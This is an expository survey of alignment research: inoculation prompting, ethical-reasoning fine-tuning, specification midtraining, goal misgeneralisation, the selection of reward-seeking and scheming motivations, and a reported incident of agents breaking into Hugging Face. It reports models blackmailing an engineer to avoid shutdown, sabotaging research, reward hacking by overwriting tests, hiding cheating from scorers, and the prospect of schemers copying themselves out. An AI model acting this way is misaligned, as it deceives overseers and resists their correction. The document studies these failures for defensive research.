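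Another experiment used a dataset that leads a model to identify as Hitler when a prompt has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did so 31% of the time. Inoculating with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing reduced the rate to at most 1% for most of the resulting models when they had no system prompt. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial when the system prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

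*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that when an invented word marks bad behaviour, prompts that negate the word often still bring the behaviour out. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the best predictor of whether a new prompt will revive the behaviour is how closely the network's activity resembles its activity under the inoculation prompt, which predicts it better than similarity between the texts does. Part of what these models learned therefore looks like a heuristic tied to a cue rather than an understanding that the behaviour was acceptable because someone had asked for it.

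Adding reasoning to the training examples makes the cue less likely to trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false answers. When they tested it with that prompt on other subjects, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned. This fell to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning, such as a remark that the user wanted a wrong answer. It fell to 6.3% when the examples came from a model that had reasoned but the researchers had deleted the reasoning, leaving only the empty markers around it. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from the content of the reasoning. The rest might, and if so, the model didn't need to repeat the reasoning to benefit from it, because it answered these test questions without reasoning.

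### Good actions with and without ethical reasoning

Anthropic has tried the same idea on good behaviour. Its Claude 4 models sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. In three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, the model took the bad option an average of 22% of the time.

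They first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept only the responses in which the AI refused the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude on about 10,000 of them. This reduced misconduct only to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test.

Next they generated responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was for the model to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only the refusals. In these, the model tended to discuss the ethics of the choice, whereas in the earlier refusals it had often just ignored the bad option. Training on the new refusals reduced misconduct to about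 3%. The same procedure increased hacking in the experiment with perfect labels, where the deleted instruction had encouraged the model to think about passing tests.

In the third dataset, the user, rather than Claude, faces the dilemma, such as whether to get round an oversight rule to reach a reasonable goal. Claude gives advice and never has to act or use a tool. Three million tokens of these dialogues produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas.

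| Added training data | Average misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice dialogues (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice dialogues without the final rewrite | 19% |

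The last row shows how much the quality of the advice matters. To make the dialogues, Claude drafted a response, reread it alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and revised it to fit that part better. Without this revision, the dialogues had almost no effect. Leaving out a different step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised misconduct only to 2%.

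"Reasoning" here means the explanation that the user sees, because the researchers turned off Claude's separate chain of thought when they made these datasets. The model was therefore learning to give its reasons in the same text as its choices.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and these models ended up behaving better than models trained with only the reinforcement learning.

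### One set of cheese preferences, two values

The advice dialogues differ from the test-like dilemmas in many respects, so they can't show that the reasons made the difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) kept the examples of behaviour fixed and changed only the reasons. They wrote two specifications (documents that describe how a model should behave) with the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One specification explained these choices by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things.

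They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents discussing the first specification and another copy on documents discussing the second. This stage, called midtraining, comes after a model has learned to predict ordinary text and before it learns to act as an assistant. Both copies then went through identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

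Models trained on the documents and then on the cheese preferences showed the values more strongly than models that had only general training after the documents. The cheese preferences therefore seem to have strengthened whichever value the documents had linked them to.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on misconduct similar to what Kutasov and colleagues studied. In their tests, an AI working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning used short conversations, while the tests involved long tasks with tools.

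They compared this with a version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason over a written specification before it answers. Their version included the method's first stage, fine-tuning on examples that contain reasoning, but not its reinforcement learning.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
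| Conversations with reasoning (first stage of deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Deliberative alignment improves with more data. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. For that model, the documents mainly reduced the number of conversations needed to do equally well, to about a tenth. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods. Training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also did better than training only on conversations with reasoning, so a model can acquire much of the benefit without imitating a chain of thought.

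Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the specification, all with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, broke them down into more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to prevent the model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules.

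### Documents against later training

Training on documents that only describe a behaviour can make a model behave worse as well as better. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on one of two sets of synthetic documents, neither of which contained an example of a hack. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as always trying to do what the user meant. In their largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. After more realistic assistant training, the worst effects, such as overwriting the test code, disappeared, and the remaining effects were much weaker.

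A larger trial was mostly negative. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training one version of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on as many documents about AIs that behave badly. Both versions then learned to reason through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The version trained on documents about good behaviour did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On most tests of conversation, the two did about equally well, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On tests with tools, there was no significant difference on average. If documents about bad AIs help as much as documents about good ones, the benefit can't come from their moral. OpenAI suggests that both sets may make alignment failures more salient to the model.

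Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a few fine-tuning examples can undo the effect of the documents. Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents favouring the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, consistent with the cheese result. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) showed an assistant choosing the cheapest crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

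The formula for the ideal observer makes this less surprising. Examples that both motives explain equally well leave the odds between them unchanged, so the documents determine which motive is more likely. But an example that only one motive explains shifts the odds towards it, however much the documents favoured the other. If each conflicting example only doubled the odds of the profit motive relative to the charter, 164 of them would multiply those odds by $2^{164}$, or about $10^{49}$. Real models don't follow the formula this closely. When Baines and colleagues reversed the experiment, with documents favouring profit and 2% of examples favouring the charter, the model still chose profit 46% of the time.

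Reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks also weakened the documents' influence. When trained on supervised examples, a Gemma model that had read about the charter followed it 34% more often than a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both models came to prefer the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues aren't sure whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

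The effect of Anthropic's documents may have lasted better because the later reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour they described. The mathematics and coding training in OpenAI's trial didn't specifically reward the behaviour its documents described. For the prime-number task, a developer might write documents explaining that the agent reports wrong tests because users want correct functions. Tasks with correct tests wouldn't contradict that explanation, but if the result of Baines and colleagues also holds here, a small share of tasks that reward the special case could override its effect.

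### Does better conduct mean better values?

Better conduct on a test that differs from the training data is some evidence of better values, unless something more limited explains it.

Differences in the amount and variety of data don't seem to fully explain these results. Kutasov and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset of test-like dilemmas and got similar results, so the number of examples can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The advice dialogues without the final rewrite covered the same topics but left misconduct at 19%, so new topics alone aren't enough. The cheese experiment controls for variety best because both models had the same fine-tuning, and they still diverged.

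Variety does have an effect of its own, though. Kutasov and colleagues found that conduct improved faster during reinforcement learning when they added descriptions of tools to the prompts, even though the tools were useless for the task. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction in a small share of a model's training, without any preparatory documents. The model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than one trained with equal compute. Even when the added examples were all about health, it improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. Broad improvement evidently doesn't require a separate stage that teaches the reasons.

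The models might also have learned a style of moral talk. The tests score what the agent does, so moral talk alone wouldn't lower the rate of blackmail. Baines and colleagues give good reason not to rely on what a model says it values. After the 164 conflicting examples, their model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but mostly ignored it at work. Kutasov and colleagues found that words and actions matched more closely in their models, where better answers to open questions about the constitution went with less blackmail.

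Moral reasoning in a model's output could also improve its conduct without amounting to a general value. After training on the advice dialogues, Claude worked through five options in the blackmail scenario, including blackmail, and chose to comply with its shutdown. It may have learned a habit of reasoning this way when a situation looks like an ethical dilemma. A failing test that treats 7 as not prime doesn't look like one, so the habit might never start there. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in tasks that reward hacking.

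Separating the effect of the reasons from the effect of everything else in a good response is harder. The instructions that produced ethical reasoning may also have made the responses more open or more cautious, and the final rewrite could have changed the advice along with its justification. A stricter control would keep every decision and replace only the argument for it with an irrelevant or bad one of the same length. If conduct improved just as much, the original arguments would not explain the improvement.

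The hardest explanation to exclude is that the models recognized the test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models can't have read about it there. They could still have learned to spot contrived dilemmas, especially from thousands that resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This explanation is less plausible for the advice dialogues, which look little like the test. The model trained on them also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. However, that assessment also consists of artificial situations, and OpenAI says its own experiments did not control for awareness of being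 tested. To exclude this explanation, researchers would have to vary only whether the model believes a situation is real and see whether the good conduct remains.

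## Which higher-level goals training favours

An agent can learn an unintended goal even when every reward in training is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This differs from ordinary failure, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

### The agent that ran past the coin

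The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

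Running right and reaching the coin earn the same reward as long as the coin is always at the right-hand end. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to run right rather than to reach the wall. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned to value a location rather than a direction. Different parts of even a small agent can therefore suggest different goals.

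The agent may have barely detected the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained CoinRun agents and tested whether their internal state could signal when to ask a supervisor for help. The methods that relied on the internal state asked for help only after the agent had made a mistake, and further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. However, Langosco and colleagues' agents must have responded to the coin a little, because they missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

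Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often.

### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the set of goals that an agent's training behaviour leaves open. Let $\theta$ be a goal, written as a reward for each possible state of the world, and let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the states the agent visited in training. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action the trained agent takes in state $s$, and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ the total reward, as $\theta$ counts it, that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ there. The training-compatible goal set is

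$$G_T = \{\theta : Q_\theta(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_\theta(s, a) \text{ for every } s \in S_{\text{train}} \text{ and every } a\}.$$

A goal belongs to the set if everything the agent did in training was the best way to achieve it. For CoinRun, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. These goals favour different actions only in levels where the coin isn't at the end, and the agent never saw such levels in training.

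In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make a similar point without assuming that the agent represents a goal internally. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a user asked for $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all values were known. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question before answering.

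Sometimes the training data contains enough information to tell two goals apart, but the agent learns the wrong one anyway. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed a monster on contact but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present throughout, so the agent concentrated on shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

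Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. They expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or comes up more often. In another of their mazes, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

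A little variety in training doesn't always stop an agent from learning an unintended goal. When the cheese in a maze was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner still relied on the location, until the region was quite large.

All these examples had correct rewards. For the coding agent whose tests wrongly treat 7 as not prime, however, the intended goal isn't in the training-compatible set, because writing a correct function would lower the agent's reward. We also can't tell from the set which of its goals an agent is likely to learn.

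### Selection through behaviour

The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, deals with both problems. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, any computation in the network that influences what the agent does. A pattern can be a reflex, such as grabbing rubbish when it comes into view, or a motivation, such as a wish to serve the user. A pattern's influence is how much the agent's behaviour would change without it, across all the situations the agent meets.

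Patterns gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. For example, a pattern that favours the special case for 7 gains influence when the tests pass. In the model, a pattern is "fit" if it gains influence in this way.

To compare motivations, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. For the coding agent, the graph starts with the agent's actions, which determine which tests pass and what score the answer gets from a reward model, a network that rates answers. The test results and the score together determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence the pattern has after training. That influence can lead to other outcomes, such as long-term power.

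One can put any motivation on this graph and ask whether an agent that pursued it competently would get high reward. An agent that wants to write correct functions will, unless a test is wrong. An agent that wants high reward always will. An agent that wants a high number in the log file where the reward is recorded will if it can raise the number only by passing the tests. But if it can edit the file, it will raise the number without raising the reward that training uses. A motivation's fitness can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

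High fitness isn't enough to predict what an agent will want, because training doesn't reach the best possible behaviour and several motivations may be equally fit. The model therefore adds a prior, which is how likely each motivation is for reasons other than the reward its behaviour earns.

### Reward-seekers, schemers and mixtures

Three kinds of agent are as fit as possible on the coding agent's graph. A reward-seeker wants reward itself, a schemer wants something it can get through influence after training, and a mixture has several narrower motivations that together earn full reward.

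Reward-seekers have close relatives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, uses that name for all agents that want to be selected or want something that leads almost directly to it. One such agent might want the highest reward for a whole episode, which is a set of actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the return on its current action. For an action at time $t$, this is

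$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If there is one reward at the end and no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, and the two agents behave alike. If rewards arrive along the way, an agent that cares only about return may sacrifice reward that belongs to other actions.

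A third related kind of agent, the influence-seeker, wants influence after training, whether or not this brings it reward. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker by truthfully offering the agent control over its own reward in an isolated setting. An ideal reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if it expected the developers to retrain it afterwards. An influence-seeker would decline, because retraining would end its influence. In practice, a reward-seeker might not believe the offer. Redwood Research also warns that developers who repeatedly train away whatever such tests reveal might end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect.

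Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, as long as influence after training helps to achieve it. The goal may depend on the context, so an agent could scheme about one subject and not about others. Training favours schemers only while getting through training is the best way to achieve their goals. If a schemer finds a better way, such as copying itself out of the developer's computers, it may give up reward to take it.

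In a mixture, each motivation needs to work only where it comes up. A coding agent could want to pass tests when there are tests, to please the user in conversation, and never to delete files. Some motivations may not be goals in the ordinary sense, because a fixed rule about what code should look like can also earn reward. After training, the agent might keep behaving much as it did during training, but new abilities could make it dangerous if one of its motivations is ambitious.

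### Does reward become the goal?

The researcher Alexander Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the "optimization target" of the agents it trains. Reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, and the agent doesn't have to represent reward at all. Suppose an agent earns reward for leaving a maze. Training strengthens processing that produces "go right" when there is an exit on the right, but not when there is a wall there. This processing has to distinguish exits from walls, so the agent will probably learn to represent both. It doesn't need to represent the stored number that records its reward to do this.

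Turner's shard theory extends this into an account of values. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards built up and that certain situations activate, such as a pull towards an exit when one is in sight. On this view, an agent's values consist of many shards, which is close to a mixture in the behavioral selection model.

Turner compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who want food and love. A critic replies that people do seem to want thriving grandchildren fairly strongly, and that further selection would strengthen this desire. The critic also argues that once an agent understands the world well, it will get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. In the prime-number problem, for example, an agent trying to write a correct function gets less reward than one trying to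 pass the test. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, should then gradually favour thinking about reward.

Turner answers that training can only strengthen what an agent does. An agent that has learned to like raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, might come to a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries instead of raspberries, it might stay out of the maze, and the larger reward would never affect it. Another critic objects that an agent able to foresee this would also foresee the reward and go in, as the planning program EfficientZero would. But programmers built EfficientZero to choose actions by the reward it predicts, so its behaviour doesn't show what an agent that chooses by learned values would do, and Turner's argument is about that kind of agent.

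Variety in training is a stronger argument against Turner's view. Suppose an agent with only narrow habits meets a new kind of task that none of them fits, but it knows enough about training to work out what would score well. Each time it acts on that knowledge and succeeds, training strengthens a motivation that applies to all tasks, while each narrow habit is strengthened only by its own kind of task. Over many kinds of task, the general motivation should become stronger than the narrow habits. For the same reason, language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising every text. But the argument is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and one reward model, because a separate motivation for each could be enough.

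In an appendix on the blog Cold Takes, the researcher Ajeya Cotra puts the burden of proof on those who expect a powerful model not to pursue whatever scores well in training. Cotra argues that they are in effect claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short of the best result, and would want to see researchers correctly predict such shortfalls many times before accepting that claim. The maze agent's preference for colour over shape shows that networks have such biases, but observing one after training is much easier than predicting it.

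More direct evidence comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave the models tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

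| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A habit of completing tasks, or any other habit that takes no account of the grader, would lead the model to break its promise about equally often under both beliefs. But the late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it thought would score well, even though the documents said its developers wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, while its response to differences between other authorities changed little.

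They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 points in the reward-hacking version. Training on a particular kind of cheating therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

These results count against the strong claim that agents never come to act on what they think is rewarded. They are compatible with shard theory if certain situations trigger the agent to think about the grader. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model may think about graders in coding tasks and not in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else, because both change their behaviour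 when their beliefs about the grader change.

### What decides between equally fit goals

If a reward-seeker, a schemer and a well-tuned mixture all score perfectly, other features of training decide which is more likely.

Simplicity may favour the reward-seeker and the schemer. Either can use one goal in every situation, while an agent with a mixture of motivations needs many, and these may take up more of the network. But a goal that is short to state may still need a lot of the network to pursue. To seek reward, an agent needs some model of what the grader rewards, which a habit of fixing failed tests doesn't require.

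The number of possible goals seems to favour schemers, because many long-term goals would lead an agent to seek influence, while only a few goals aim at something close to reward. Krakovna and Kramar give an exact version of this kind of counting argument. In their example, an agent enters a state it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. If it shuts down, it receives the reward of the shutdown state once. If it carries on, it can reach any of $n$ other states and revisit them, receiving their reward each time.

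Any goal under which shutting down is best must assign the shutdown state a higher value than each of the $n$ other states. Swapping that value with the value of one of the other states makes carrying on best, because the agent can then collect the high value repeatedly. The swap doesn't affect training, because the agent never visited any of these states during training. There are $n$ possible swaps, so each goal under which shutting down is best has at least $n$ counterparts under which carrying on is best. Carrying on is therefore best under at least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals, or 90% if $n$ is 9.

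The proof requires that rewards are never negative and lose little value with delay, and that the agent cannot return to any state from training. To turn the share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. They say this assumption needs further study, and the game experiments are evidence against it. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents several times from different random starting points and got the same substitute goals. Training evidently produces some compatible goals more often than others, so counting them is little help in predicting an agent's goal.

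Pressure for speed tends to favour mixtures and work against schemers, for the same reason that time pressure favours heuristics over planning. But reward-seekers and schemers can also use quick habits for familiar tasks.

The order of training may also matter. If training penalises obvious special cases early on, the agent may stop trying anything similar and so never discover a subtler hack that the grader would have rewarded. Another agent that happened to find the subtle hack first could end up with quite different motivations after the same tasks and reward rule.

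Finally, training can change an agent's beliefs instead of its motivations. Suppose an agent that wants to help the user loses reward in the prime-number task for refusing to special-case 7. It might come to care more about passing tests, or it might come to believe that users want special cases. Both changes lead to the same code in this task, but only the agent with the false belief would change its behaviour if a user explained what they wanted.

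### Characters learned from text

Before this selection starts, a language model has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an assistant's goals come mostly from this earlier learning. Predicting a story or an argument requires modelling what the people in it believe and want, so the network learns to simulate many kinds of character. Later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each example in that training raises the probability of the kinds of character who would give the response it contains.

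This account explains why training a model on insecure code can lead it to give harmful advice, since a person who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to give harmful advice too. It also predicts that training on descriptions of an assistant can shape its behaviour without any examples of that behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German.

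Some of an assistant's odder behaviour also seems to come from stories. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing its secret goal. Claude continued by describing the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. It is much more likely that the model picked a goal that an AI in such a text would have.

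Evidence from inside networks supports the same conclusion. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that the feature with the most control over broad misconduct in GPT-4o was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in several models' activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists before assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find features left over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

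They are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. In one of their experiments, a user described two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and said that a coin toss would decide between them. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. In one example, it assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. In most versions, the base model gave each result about 50%. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing.

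A network might also acquire a goal that none of its characters has. If developers reward it for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if no single character had that goal. Marks and colleagues expect longer reinforcement learning to create more opportunities for such goals to form, because it can teach new abilities. They add that their model did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour in 2025, when such training grew a lot, but they describe this as an intuition.

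The o3 results from Højmark and colleagues have two possible explanations. The growing attention to the grader could be a new goal that reinforcement learning built, or training could have moved the Assistant towards a familiar kind of character, such as a student who studies only what will be on the exam. Because the persona selection model can easily accommodate the second explanation, the results are only a weak test of that model.

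### Weighing the prior against reward

A simple formula shows how a strong prior and a small difference in reward trade off. Give each motivation $i$ a prior $p_i$ and an average reward $r_i$, and let its weight after training be

$$w_i \propto p_i\, e^{s r_i},$$

where $s$ measures how strongly training has selected for reward. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose pretraining and early fine-tuning give the intended motivation a prior of 0.90 and reward-seeking a prior of 0.01. One training task in ten has a wrong test, so the intended motivation earns 0.90 on average, while reward-seeking earns 1.00. The two draw level when

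$$0.90\, e^{0.90 s} = 0.01\, e^{s}, \quad \text{or} \quad s = \frac{\ln 90}{0.10} \approx 45.$$

Counting only these two motivations, the weight shifts as follows:

| Selection strength $s$ | Intended motivation | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 45 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 98.9% |

If developers corrected most of the wrong tests, so that the intended motivation earned 0.98, the crossover would not come until $s$ reached 225. Inoculation prompting could remove the crossover, because an agent that wants to follow instructions would then also earn full reward and keep its 90 to 1 advantage. A schemer also earns 1.00, so in this formula the odds between schemers and reward-seekers depend only on the prior, however strong the selection.

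The comparison changes if it includes a mixture of narrow habits. Suppose the mixture has a prior of 0.08 and a reward of 0.97, because it handles most wrong tests but not all. It overtakes the intended motivation at an $s$ of about 35 and has the largest weight until reward-seeking overtakes it at about 69. At 45, where the intended motivation and reward-seeking have equal weight, the mixture has about half the total weight of the three. Narrow habits could therefore dominate in an agent for a long period, even if reward-seeking would eventually overtake them.

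The formula treats motivations as separate competitors, though they may share most of their machinery. It gives each one a fixed reward, whereas an agent's reward depends on what it has already learned to do. It also overstates how easily rare motivations grow. In the earlier example with two kinds of reasoning, the push on each was proportional to how often the agent used it. A motivation that never affects behaviour would not grow at all, and one that affects 1% of runs would get only a small push, so real training could take much longer to reach the crossover.

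The formula doesn't account for the order of training either, or for developers testing agents and changing the training when they dislike the results. It also leaves out reflection, in which an agent reasons about its own goals and may change them in ways that reward never selected for.

### What the OpenAI agents wanted

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

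This fits reward-seeking better than a wish to do the task as intended or a simple habit of looking for answers. The agents already had a way to get the answers but thought the scorer would reject them, so they tried to find out what it would accept. An agent that wants a high score can work out that it needs to understand the scorer, whereas an agent with only narrow habits would need a habit that covered this unusual situation.

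Pure reward-seeking is a weaker explanation for how the agents treated one another. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped others when doing so did nothing for their own task. Some even risked their own success by volunteering for experiments to get information for the group. An agent that wanted only the reward for its own episode would have let others take those risks. These agents may have had a mixture of goals, with both a strong interest in scores and a willingness to help their peers. Or they may have treated the group's success as their own, perhaps because training had rewarded cooperation.

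There is less evidence of scheming. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their attempts to hide cheating targeted the automatic scorer. A schemer trying to reach deployment would also have had good reason to avoid a large, conspicuous break-in. However, the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and a motive can affect behaviour without appearing there.

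The best fit therefore seems to be a mixture of goals in which score-seeking is strong. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published two months before the incident, likewise covers agents that are only partly motivated by reward or something close to it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The agents could have learned to help one another because training rewarded it, or they could have picked up the habit from human text.

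## When a goal overrides a heuristic

An agent with a wider goal can follow its learned heuristics almost all the time if they usually serve that goal, and reason from the goal only when something signals that the usual response may fail. For example, a coding agent that wants to give users correct software can change code until the tests pass without thinking about users, because in most projects this produces correct software. But when a test wrongly treats 7 as not prime, something has to interrupt the habit. The agent can then work out what the user would want, and report the test instead of adding a special case to make it pass.

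### Two levels of moral thinking

The philosopher R. M. Hare described an arrangement like this for human morality in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare, a utilitarian, held that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. Working this out for every act would take more knowledge and time than anyone has, and people tend to bias the calculation in their own favour. Hare therefore divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as keeping promises. Upbringing attaches strong feelings to these principles, so breaking a promise feels bad even when it is the right thing to do. At the critical level, people use the facts and everyone's preferences to work out what would be best.

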